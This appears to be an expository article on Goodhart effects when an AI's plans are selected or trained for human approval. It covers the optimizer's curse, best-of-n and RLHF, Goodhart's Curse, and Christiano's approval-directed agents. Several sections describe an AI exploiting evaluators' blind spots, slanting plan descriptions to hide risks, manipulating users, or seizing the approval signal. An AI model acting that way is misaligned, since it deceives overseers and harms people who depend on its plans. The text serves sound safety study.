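# Goodhart effects when AI plans are optimized against human approval

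## How people come to approve an AI's plan

Many designs for controlling a capable AI system require a person to approve the system's plan before it is carried out. This lets the person reject bad plans, but it is a weaker safeguard when the system chooses plans by how much people will approve of them. People approve of plans that look good to them. Some of those plans are bad, and a system that searches hard for approval tends to find them. Researchers call this a Goodhart effect, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. When someone optimizes a measurable proxy for what they want, the proxy becomes less closely linked to what they want.

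Here, a plan is a proposed course of action that the AI describes to an evaluator before anyone carries it out. The evaluator, which can be a person, a group or another AI model, gives each plan an approval score. An operator is an evaluator with the authority to have the plan carried out.

The operator states a task, and the AI generates candidate plans, anywhere from a handful to millions. It obtains an approval score $A(p)$ for each plan $p$, either by asking evaluators or, because human evaluation is slow and expensive, by running a model that predicts their answers. It then offers the operator the plan with the highest score. If the operator accepts, the AI carries out the plan; if not, it tries again. Let $V(p)$ be how good the plan's results would actually be. The procedure never uses $V(p)$, so the operator gets a good plan only to the extent that $A$ tracks $V$ among the plans at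 the very top of the ranking.

### Choosing among bids

Suppose a homeowner wants a cellar dug under an old house and, not being an engineer, ranks the contractors' bids by how convincing they are. The true value of a bid is how good its results would be by the standard people care about, which here means a dry cellar and a house that still stands straight in twenty years. Convincingness is the proxy, the measurable stand-in for true value. It is a reasonable proxy because careful builders tend to write careful bids, so picking the more convincing of two bids will usually beat tossing a coin.

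Suppose, though, that the homeowner doesn't know that the clay under the street needs a drainage layer. A bid that omits the layer loses no marks, and it may gain some for being cheaper and shorter. The homeowner has a blind spot, a kind of flaw in the work that an evaluator reliably fails to notice or mark down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces blind spots to compression. An evaluator reduces many features of a piece of work to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

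An error of judgment can do harm only if it changes how the options rank. A homeowner who rates every bid ten points too high still hires the same builder. Wahi (2026) gives the formal version in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*: if the score equals the true value plus a constant, it ranks everything correctly, and picking the top scorer from a larger pool cannot systematically make the outcome worse.

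Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects its outputs for a high score. A homeowner choosing between two contractors' bids applies little pressure. The pressure grows if the homeowner collects two hundred bids, or if the contractors study which phrases won earlier jobs and rewrite their bids to match.

### Three ways in which approval becomes a target

The most direct way for an AI to find a plan that people will approve is explicit search. The AI uses a model of how evaluators rate plans to look for the one with the highest predicted rating, much as a chess program looks through moves for the most promising position. It can assemble a plan from parts, keeping any change in wording or substance that raises the predicted rating. The search may well produce plans that no person would have thought of.

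Best-of-n selection is cruder. A model produces $n$ candidates in its ordinary way, and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_i$ the $i$-th candidate and $r$ the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as reranking, which needs no further training and which developers can add to almost any model. Although the model doesn't change, Wahi points out that a single round of best-of-n can exploit a scorer's mistakes. The chance of finding a particular mistake depends on how often the model produces the output that the scorer misjudges and on how many candidates it draws. The technique also applies to physical actions. In the robot-control models that *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) examines, selecting from larger pools increasingly favored candidates with over-optimistic scores.

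With training on ratings, the selection happens before the operator arrives. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts those preferences as a score. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

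$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before this training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement counts against the score. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge, in which case the trained model inherits pressure toward the judge's blind spots.

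An operator can easily overlook this kind of selection. A trained model may offer a single plan without searching through alternatives, yet many thousands of earlier ratings may have shaped that plan. Revising a model's standing instructions can have a similar lasting effect. Wahi reports a production system in which one such revision raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised instructions had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

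### Checking a plan that nobody selected for approval

In explicit search, best-of-n and training, the evaluator's judgment helps decide which plan the evaluator sees. In an ordinary inspection, by contrast, a structural engineer uses soil tables and the building code to design a cellar that will carry the load of the house, and the homeowner then reads the design and approves or rejects it. The homeowner still has the same blind spot, but the engineer's process did not push the design toward it.

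Choosing the most convincing of many plans can make a mistaken approval much more likely than checking one plan at random. Suppose one of fifty bids omits the drainage layer, and the omission makes it the most convincing bid. A homeowner who draws one bid at random and checks it will get the flawed bid one time in fifty, and will wrongly accept it. A homeowner who reads all fifty just as carefully and takes the most convincing will choose the flawed bid every time.

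An evaluator's track record therefore does not carry over from one situation to the other. Suppose a review board passes 2% of seriously flawed plans in tests. That figure holds for plans like those tested, but it gives little guidance about plans that a search selected because the board would pass them, since the search may have favored the kinds of flawed plans the board misses. This can happen without anyone intending it. Wahi notes that an optimizer does not need to represent the evaluator's weakness, because keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate them on that weakness.

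Where convincingness tracks quality, the most convincing of fifty bids is better than a random one, and a homeowner who forgoes selection loses that benefit. Checking a design is also hard to separate from selecting for approval in practice. An engineer who wants the commission has some idea of what clients like, and an inspection is only a check if its rejections don't influence the design process. If the homeowner keeps sending designs back until one pleases, the inspection has become best-of-n selection with the candidates arriving one at a time. The same is true when an operator rejects an AI's plans and asks for another.

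Public works provide a human precedent. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013) compared forecasts with results for large transport projects. Across 258 projects in 20 countries, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than estimated at the decision to build, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. In a second set of 208 projects, rail lines carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Flyvbjerg argues that governments fund the projects that "look best on paper", and that, other things being equal, these are the ones with the largest underestimates of cost and overestimates of benefit.

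He attributes this mainly to deliberate misrepresentation, and his interviews support that. A British planner told him that planners often know a budget is too low, but that admitting high costs would reduce the chance of national funding. He also argues that honest errors would scatter around zero, but these errors do not. This second argument is weaker because his data cover projects that won approval, and anyone who picks the best-looking of many honest but noisy estimates will tend to pick one that is too optimistic. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, can produce overruns even when nobody lies, though lying makes them worse.

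### Goodhart's law

Economists saw the general pattern in monetary policy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that central banks began using the quantity of money to guide policy in the early 1970s. Each country chose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

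At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that any regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, about the auditing of universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

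Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, but Goodhart's fits the approval of plans more closely. The regularity here is that plans people approve of tend to be good. This may hold for past plans, which people mostly wrote to get something done. The pressure comes when an AI's plans are optimized for approval. Neither sentence specifies how far the relationship will decay. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the failure as pushing a metric until further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". Ineffective optimization raises approval without changing true value, whereas harmful optimization lowers true value.

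### From wishes to plans

The question of whether people can safely approve a powerful AI's plans grew out of an older question about wishes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's center. The device fulfills the request through a gas main explosion that hurls her body into the air.

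In Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the device strongly avoids any future in which its owner presses it. As the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. This future scores well by the device's standard because the owner never pressed the button. The story is an early example of what happens when the absence of a human objection becomes part of the target. The essay's own subject is how much information is needed to specify what people value, and Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 to say that he was not making a claim in it about what an AI could predict or understand.

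Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a genie as an AI that carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign as one that acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range goals. Either might describe its plan to the user before acting. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, suggests that such a preview may not help much. The machine has to summarize, because the future contains far more detail than a short conversation can cover. If it is wrong about the user's values and doesn't know where the mistake lies, it cannot know which detail to point out. A preview can therefore fail even when the machine isn't trying to win approval.

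Yudkowsky developed the genie into a proposal around 2015 and 2016. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website to which he contributed heavily, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with broad human-like or greater ability) that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope so that a bounded amount of effort completes it. The entry gives several reasons why this might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. The machine can query its user before and during the job, and it needs only as much power as the job requires. Explaining what counts as curing cancer without killing patients, though hard, may also be easier than explaining everything people value. The entry lists several unsolved problems, including how such a machine could explain things to its programmers without searching for whatever explanation they would rate best.

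In a discussion beneath the entry, Yudkowsky (2015) debated Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who favored approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate highest. Yudkowsky preferred a genie that would describe its plans and their likely consequences for people to check. Christiano replied that a machine able to predict the user's answers could do nearly as well with far fewer interruptions. Yudkowsky suspected that an approval-directed design would seek out a proposal that it correctly predicted the user would approve, and that would kill the user. Christiano thought a trained classifier could recognize most instructions to which a person would strongly object. He granted that something might go wrong if plans were optimized to get past the classifier, but said such optimization "seems like it should never ever happen". Both saw a danger in plans optimized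 against a judge, but they disagreed about whether a sensible design would ever produce such plans.

In March 2016 Yudkowsky's *Safe plan identification and verification* made the human check part of the problem. People must give the machine enough examples, answers and instructions that (a) it can recognize outcomes in which it has done the task, (b) it can generate an acceptable plan for reaching one without bad side effects, and (c) the user can verify, through further questions, that the plan is acceptable. The note does not specify how (b) and (c) should connect. The machine might work out a plan from what it has learned about the task and its side effects and then submit it for a genuine check by the user. Or it might generate plans according to their chance of passing (c).

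Yudkowsky's *User maximization*, dated a week later, names the mistake in the second design. If the quantity an AI maximizes depends in part on how the user responds, its designer has told it to "optimize the user". His example is an AI that maximizes the probability of carrying out the user's instructions, which it can raise by getting easier instructions. Similarly, an AI that maximizes the probability of passing a user's check can raise it by improving the plan or by finding one whose faults this particular user will miss.

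## Why a hard search finds flaws that evaluators miss

The argument that a hard search tends to find plans whose faults people miss starts from the optimizer's curse. In the optimizer's curse, every estimate is unbiased, and the only mistake is taking the highest one at face value.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company has analysts estimate the value of several investments and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repeated studies, the estimates for each investment would average out to its true value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the company should still expect its pick to be worth less than estimated, because picking the highest estimate favors investments whose estimates happened to come out too high.

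In the simplest case, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the option chosen for having the highest estimate falls short of it by that much on average. The average shortfall rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

The shortfall is largest when the options are equally good, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall drops to 0.54 and the best of the three options is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the shortfall is 0.07. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54.

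Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The first step holds because no option is worth more than $i'$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the overestimate on the left averages at least zero. This is true whatever the shape of the error distribution.

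Errors that all the options share do less harm than independent errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options. Analysts are equally likely to rate each one too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the two errors are independent, the company has a 75% chance of picking an overrated option, because it does so whenever at least one option is overrated. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50%, and the company's estimate is right on average.

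The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is excessive optimism about the chosen option, and that the choice itself may be sensible. If every estimate is equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. An operator who faced only this problem could approve the AI's top plan and allow for somewhat worse results than estimated.

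### When the worst options are the hardest to judge

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can go wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In the Arbital entry *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky imagines ten possible actions. Five are worth \$10 each, and their estimates have a standard error of \$2. The other five are worth −\$20 each, and their estimates have a standard error of \$100. Although all ten estimates are unbiased, Yudkowsky says that one of the bad actions is likely to have the highest estimate.

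The highest estimate among the five good actions is usually about \$12. For a bad action to beat it, its estimate must be at least \$32 too high, which happens 37% of the time when the standard error is \$100. The chance that all five bad actions fall short is about $0.63^5$, or 10%, so a bad action wins about 90% of the time. The winner's estimate averages roughly \$99, but its true value averages −\$17. Picking one of the ten actions at random would do better, averaging −\$5.

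Searching through more options can lead to a worse choice. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* simulates a stock trader who asks a computer to forecast her profit at randomly chosen selling dates and then sells on the date with the highest forecast. The forecasts are unbiased but noisier for later dates. As she collects more forecasts, her average profit falls, and eventually she does worse than if she had sold on a random date. The extra forecasts give the noisy dates more chances to produce a large overestimate, which she then selects.

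Something similar can happen in people's careers. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which exceptional success can be a sign of low merit, because it tends to occur in settings where early luck builds on itself. When reviewers score plans, an unfamiliar kind of plan is the equivalent of a noisy date. Reviewers who judge ordinary building plans to within a few percent may be far off on a novel one, and the highest scores will then tend to go to novel plans they have overrated.

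### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's Curse". If people's true values are $V$ and a powerful AI "neutrally" optimizes a proxy $U$, the AI will tend to find places where $U$ is higher than $V$. By "neutrally" he means that the AI is not optimizing for low $V$, unlike an evil genie that understands a wish and looks for a way to spoil it.

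The mechanism is easiest to see if the approval score of a plan $p$ is split into two parts:

$$A(p) = V(p) + E(p)$$

Here $E(p)$ is the evaluators' error about that plan. A search for high $A$ can find plans with high $V$, high $E$, or some of each, without distinguishing between them. At first, better plans may be the easiest way to gain approval. But true value often has a ceiling, since a cellar can only be so dry and a budget can only buy so much. If the errors have no comparable ceiling, a search that has used up the easy improvements in $V$ can raise $A$ further only by raising $E$.

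Yudkowsky expects the problem to grow with the AI's power, since a stronger search covers more possibilities and can find smaller loopholes. An evaluator's clean record with a weak system is therefore poor evidence that it will judge a strong one correctly. The problem can arise even if the AI never draws up a list of options. Many systems improve an output in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest, and if the score contains an error that increases in some direction, the steps will follow it.

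### Why correcting the scores moves the problem

An obvious response is to trust very high scores less. Smith and Winkler recommended this, and Luke Muehlhauser presented their method to a wider audience in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The decision-maker combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how good such options usually are. In the simplest version, where true values and errors both follow bell curves, the revised estimate is

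$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v - m)$$

where $m$ is the average true value of the options, $\tau$ the standard deviation of those true values, and $\sigma$ the standard error of this particular estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the more the formula pulls it back toward the average.

This correction works very well on Yudkowsky's ten actions, whose true values have an average of −\$5 and a standard deviation of \$15. It lowers a bad action's estimate from \$96 to about −\$3 and barely changes a good action's estimate of \$12. A bad action would now need an estimate of about \$770 to win. The correction also worked in the stock-trading simulation, where it made additional forecasts useful again, even though none of the trader's hypotheses described the forecasts exactly.

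The formula works only with the right $\sigma$, however. Someone who wrongly believes all ten estimates are accurate to within \$2 will revise the \$96 only to \$94, and the bad action still ranks first. Evaluators with a blind spot make the same mistake, because they don't know their judgment is unreliable for the plans in question. If the AI searches for the highest corrected score, it will tend to find plans whose correction is too small. *AISC team report*, a study of ways to limit optimization, adds that the best-looking actions usually lie far from the cases for which designers have good data, so the correction depends most on prior guesswork for the actions where it matters most.

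A more ambitious response is to change the AI's goal so that it treats approval only as evidence of what people want. Yudkowsky answers this by distinguishing people's real values, $V$, from the target the designers formally gave the AI, $T$, and the AI's current estimate of that target, $U$. As the AI learns more, $U$ approaches $T$, which removes one source of error, but learning about $T$ doesn't close the gap between $T$ and $V$.

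His example is an AI whose target is whatever human brains want in some formally specified sense. At first the AI is unsure what that is, so it listens when people shout "stop". Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that, by the formal definition, people want heroin most. Its uncertainty no longer protects people, because it is now certain about its target and learns nothing from the shouting.

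Designers might tell the AI to aim for the verdict that evaluators would reach after a week of reflection. This is a better target than a first impression and would probably eliminate many bad plans. But if a homeowner wouldn't discover within a week that the clay needs a drainage layer, a plan without one will still pass, however accurately the AI predicts the verdict.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski examined the claim that uncertainty about the correct scoring rule solves the problem. He argues that if each of several rules is slightly wrong, a weighted average of them is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees no reason to expect that it will never fail. Even if one of the rules is exactly right, an AI that maximizes the average may score badly on that rule to score well on the others. In the worst case, the AI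 is guaranteed to take the correct rule into account only if that rule has more than half the weight. The usual mathematical guarantees also require the correct rule to be among those averaged.

Stuart Armstrong, whose work Demski was answering, replied that the worst case is too pessimistic. If the value people place on an outcome drops steeply whenever something important is lost, and the designers build that fact into all the candidate rules, an AI has much less to gain by sacrificing the correct rule. Armstrong also proposed constructing the set of rules so that it must include the correct one. The exchange did not settle whether such additions can remove the problem or only reduce it.

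### One flawed plan in a thousand

A small model shows how quickly a rare flaw can come to dominate the submitted plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that also makes it look better, the way leaving out the drainage layer makes a bid cheaper. The scores of sound plans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The scores of flawed plans follow N(3,1), so they average three points higher. An AI generates $n$ plans independently and submits the one with the highest score.

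Let $\varepsilon = 0.001$ be the share of flawed plans, $\varphi$ the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution, which gives the probability of a value below a given point. The probability that the winner is flawed is

$$P_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} n\,\varepsilon\,\varphi(s-3)\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(s)+\varepsilon\,\Phi(s-3)\big]^{\,n-1}\,ds$$

The factor $n$ appears because any of the plans could win. The next two terms give the chance that a given plan is flawed and scores $s$. The bracket is the chance that another plan scores below $s$, and raising it to the power $n-1$ gives the chance that all the others do.

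To see how much harm this does, suppose also that the evaluators judge sound plans perfectly, so a sound plan's value equals its score, and that a flawed plan has a value of −10.

| Plans compared ($n$) | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.5% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 33% | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 83% | −7.7 |
| 100,000 | 99% | −9.8 |

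Comparing more plans helps at first. An operator who compares 100 plans does much better than one who takes the first plan offered, despite the higher risk of a flaw. But an operator who compares 1,000 does worse than one who takes the first. The winning plan's approval score keeps rising throughout, so the operator can't detect the decline from the scores.

The reason is that flawed plans are rare overall but common among the highest scorers. At a given score $s$, the odds that a plan is flawed are

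$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\varphi(s-3)}{\varphi(s)} = \frac{1}{999}\,e^{\,3s-4.5}$$

The odds that a plan is flawed are about 1 to 11 at a score of 3, 1 to 1 at 3.8, and 36 to 1 at 5. The best of ten thousand sound plans would typically score about 3.85, so by that stage the search is working in a range where most plans are flawed. The evaluators' judgment is no worse than it was for the first plan, and they make no mistakes about 999 of every 1,000 plans.

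### Four ways for approval and value to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. All four can occur when a city asks an AI for a plan to reduce flooding and a panel of engineers scores the candidate plans.

Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse. The panel's scores contain some random error, so the plan to raise the levees probably won partly on merit and partly by luck, such as a reviewer overestimating how fast the contractor works. If merit and luck vary equally among the plans, luck accounts, on average, for half of the winner's lead over the average plan. The levees are still worth building, but the city should expect less from them than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because any inexact measure produces it.

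In the extremal variant, the search reaches plans unlike those from which people learned to trust the measure. Suppose more pumping capacity always meant less flooding in past projects, so the panel gives higher scores to plans with more capacity. The highest-scoring plan then has pumps far larger than any the city has built, and they lower the water table so much that the ground sinks and buildings crack. The panel's rule was accurate only within the range of past projects.

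Garrabrant's earlier *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a minimal numerical example. The proxy is a whole number chosen at random from 0 to 1,000, and the true value equals the proxy, except at 1,000, where it is 0. The two are almost perfectly correlated, yet someone who picks the highest proxy gets the worst possible result. The flawed plans in the 1-in-1,000 model behave in much the same way, since a higher score suggests a better plan only up to a point, after which it suggests a worse one.

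A causal failure occurs when someone raises the measure directly, bypassing whatever made it informative. Past plans with a long section on risks tended to be good because the careful engineers who wrote them also thought about risks. The panel could reasonably use that section's length to choose between plans that engineers have already written. But if the AI adds thirty pages on risks to a careless plan, the score goes up and the plan remains careless. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

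Finally, in the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal exploits the measure. A pump manufacturer that knows how the panel scores plans could give the AI flattering data about its pumps, so that the winning plan depends on them for decades. The AI could also be the adversary, if the plan serves a goal of its own. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Garrabrant notes that an adversary doesn't have to corrupt the measure everywhere. Controlling the top of the ranking is enough, because only the top plan will be carried out.

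*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this classification, arguing that the regressional variant is not what Goodhart's law was originally about and that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. The first objection matters for plans because, if the panel's errors are equally large for every plan and unrelated to the plan's merit, regressional Goodhart only makes the city too optimistic. A strong case against searching for approval therefore requires one of the other mechanisms, or errors that are much larger for some plans than for others. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization that designers should be able to avoid, though he agrees that regressional error is inevitable if they optimize without limit.

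### Accidental flaws and plans shaped to persuade

So far, most of the flawed plans have been accidents. The AI generated them in the ordinary course of its work, and the selection process kept them because the evaluators did not mark them down. A search can also change how a plan looks to the evaluators. If $d$ is the description that accompanies plan $p$, an AI that may choose both is solving

$$\max_{p,\,d}\; A(p,d)$$

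and for any given plan it will keep whichever description wins the most approval. That might be the clearest description. It might also be one that puts the main risk in a subordinate clause, or that flatters the reader's known preferences.

Selection alone can produce such a description, even if the system wrote every draft in good faith. Persuasion also makes a given flaw more dangerous. Suppose, in the 1-in-1,000 model, that a more persuasive description adds one more point to the score of every flawed plan and leaves the sound ones unchanged. With 1,000 plans to choose from, the chance of a flawed winner rises from 33% to 53%. It can't exceed 63%, the chance that the batch contains a flawed plan.

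An AI that can influence its users as well as its descriptions may engage in what Yudkowsky calls user maximization. The danger arises when the formula that the AI maximizes includes the users' response as a variable the AI can affect. Suppose an AI starts work on Monday and maximizes the chance that the city council will approve its plan on Friday. It can benefit from anything that makes the council more agreeable by then, such as a week of alarming briefings about the alternatives.

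In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues that if any step toward an AI's goal involves its users, the AI by default has a reason to influence them, whatever the goal is.

Designers could have the AI aim at the answer that Monday's council would have given. The AI would then gain nothing by changing the council's mood during the week. But a slanted description could still mislead Monday's council, which has the same blind spots as Friday's. Preventing an AI from influencing its users is therefore a separate task from preventing it from finding plans that they misjudge.

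### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the search can reach flawed plans. If only one plan in a million had the flaw, an AI that drew 10,000 plans from the same model would submit a flawed one about 0.2% of the time, compared with 83% when the flaw affects one plan in 1,000. Rarity therefore protects systems that choose among a modest number of ordinary outputs, though less so if there are many kinds of flaw, since their frequencies add up. It gives little protection against a search that builds plans piece by piece toward a higher score, which doesn't have to wait for a flaw to turn up by chance. Christiano's main reply to Yudkowsky was that a sensible design would never run that kind of search, and Yudkowsky himself lists mild optimization, which deliberately stops short of the highest score, as a possible remedy.

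Flawed plans must also score at least as well as sound ones at the top of the ranking. If the flaw had no effect on scores, the share of flawed winners would stay at 0.1% however many plans the AI compared. If it lowered a plan's score by three points, a harder search would eliminate nearly all flawed plans. This happens with defects that evaluators can see, which is why selection by approval often works. But flawed plans don't have to score higher on average. If their scores had the same mean as those of sound plans but twice the spread, they would still make up about half of the plans that scored 4.5.

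One reason to expect hidden flaws to raise scores is that neglecting what evaluators can't see frees resources for what they can. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth discusses a model of this that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, every good feature of the world uses some of a limited supply of resources. If the proxy used for scoring leaves out some features, maximizing it drives all of them to their lowest possible level, because the resources they use could have raised the score instead. Similarly, a builder whose client cannot judge drainage has an incentive to spend the drainage money on the staircase.

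The third assumption is that evaluators don't correct for selection. In the 1-in-1,000 model, evaluators who knew the odds would treat a score of 5 as a warning. Their best choice would be a plan that scored about 2.6, the point where the danger of a flaw begins to outweigh the benefit of a higher score. To find that point, they would need to know how common the flaw is, how much it adds to the score and how much damage it does. They could learn this from experience if results came quickly and mistakes did little harm. The argument is strongest for plans whose results take years to appear or can't be reversed.

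Even with these assumptions, nobody has a complete account of when Goodhart's Curse applies. Yudkowsky writes in his entry that the exact conditions "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". He gives a counterexample, credited to another contributor, in which true value and the proxy are positively correlated and jointly normal. Choosing the option with the highest proxy score then yields less true value than the score suggests, but the true value will probably still be very high, and no other rule based on the proxy does better. For example, if the score is the sum of true value and error, which are independent and both follow N(0,1), the best-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. Doubling the number of options raises both averages. Whether true value keeps rising depends largely on how common very large errors are compared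 with very large true values.

Sören Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, a comment on the entry, suggests that the missing condition involves flexibility. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, because the small effects of changing many pixels can add up to a large one. The two-variable example has too few variables for this. A long written plan is more like the picture, because it has thousands of details that an optimizer can adjust.

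Neth looks for conditions on what people value. In one of his examples, true value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero, and limited resources require that $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximizing happiness alone gives $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. If the world began with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, true value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though the optimizer has eliminated beauty.

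Neth shows that maximizing a proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing if a condition he calls Actual Balance holds. The condition is that the present world contains more than the minimum of some feature the proxy omits, and that every possible world with only the minimum of that feature would be worse than the present one. He considers this plausible for many of the things people care about. His result describes only where the optimization ends up, and doesn't establish how far people can optimize before true value falls below its starting point.

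## Maximizing approval with step-by-step review and AI help

Paul Christiano accepts that approval and true value can diverge when an AI searches hard for actions people approve of, but he thinks an AI that takes the action people would rate highest could still be safe. In his proposal, people rate one action at a time, with help from AI systems about as capable as the one they are judging.

### Hugh and Arthur

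Christiano described the approval-directed agent in December 2014 through two characters, a human overseer named Hugh and an AI named Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating $R(a)$ that Hugh would give each available action $a$ if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\right]$$

A goal-directed agent, by contrast, takes whatever action it expects to serve its goal best. In chess it plays to win, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. If Arthur is a strong player, this wastes his skill, since he makes a move only if it looks good to both of them. Christiano proposes strengthening Hugh along with Arthur. Hugh starts by overseeing a simple agent, then uses it to help him judge a slightly better one, and so on.

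In a more concrete version of the proposal, Hugh reviews only a small random share of actions, scoring each from −1 to 1 before it is carried out. The system carries out the rest immediately. Training teaches Arthur to always choose the action that would score highest if Hugh reviewed it.

Christiano argues that this design fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur would just do sloppy work. Christiano says Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved actions that concealed the problem. By contrast, an AI with a badly specified goal would pursue the wrong goal with all its ability and would have a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. The design also commits people to very little in advance, because Hugh can approve changes to Arthur's reasoning and even a change of overseer.

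The argument works better for careless ratings than for exploitable ones. Arthur gains nothing if Hugh is equally careless about every action, but if Hugh is careless about drainage in particular, plans without drainage will score well and Arthur will choose them. Christiano's exception for concealed problems is therefore a large one, because a search for approval tends to keep concealed flaws.

Even accurate predictions of Hugh's ratings can lead to bad choices if he uses the scale badly. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes a 1% risk of disaster. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect the stakes. If he would give a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, Arthur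 takes the detour because its expected rating is higher than the 0.99 for crossing.

### Four reasons to tolerate maximization

Christiano's Arbital essay *In defense of maximization* opens with the case against his own proposal. The highest-rated action might be one that the overseer misunderstands, or one backed by an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely viewing a proposed action could compromise the overseer's computer and hand over control of the approval signal. Christiano grants that an approval-maximizer seeks out such failures, then gives four reasons why he thinks people can manage them.

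People approve actions rather than outcomes. The Outcome Pump could exploit anything in the physical world that satisfied its owner's wish, but Arthur can exploit only Hugh's judgment of a proposed action. This helps more when the action is small. "Email the surveyor" leaves little room for a hidden flaw, while a forty-page construction plan leaves a lot. Hugh can rate the plan only by forecasting its consequences, so errors in his forecast also affect his rating.

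Christiano also expects the overseer to have help from other AI systems of comparable power. They could point out misunderstandings, find the strongest objection to a proposal or correct the overseer's reasoning. The overseer might also moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals. Much of the case for this approach depends on this help, because it could reduce the overseer's blind spots as fast as the search gets better at finding them.

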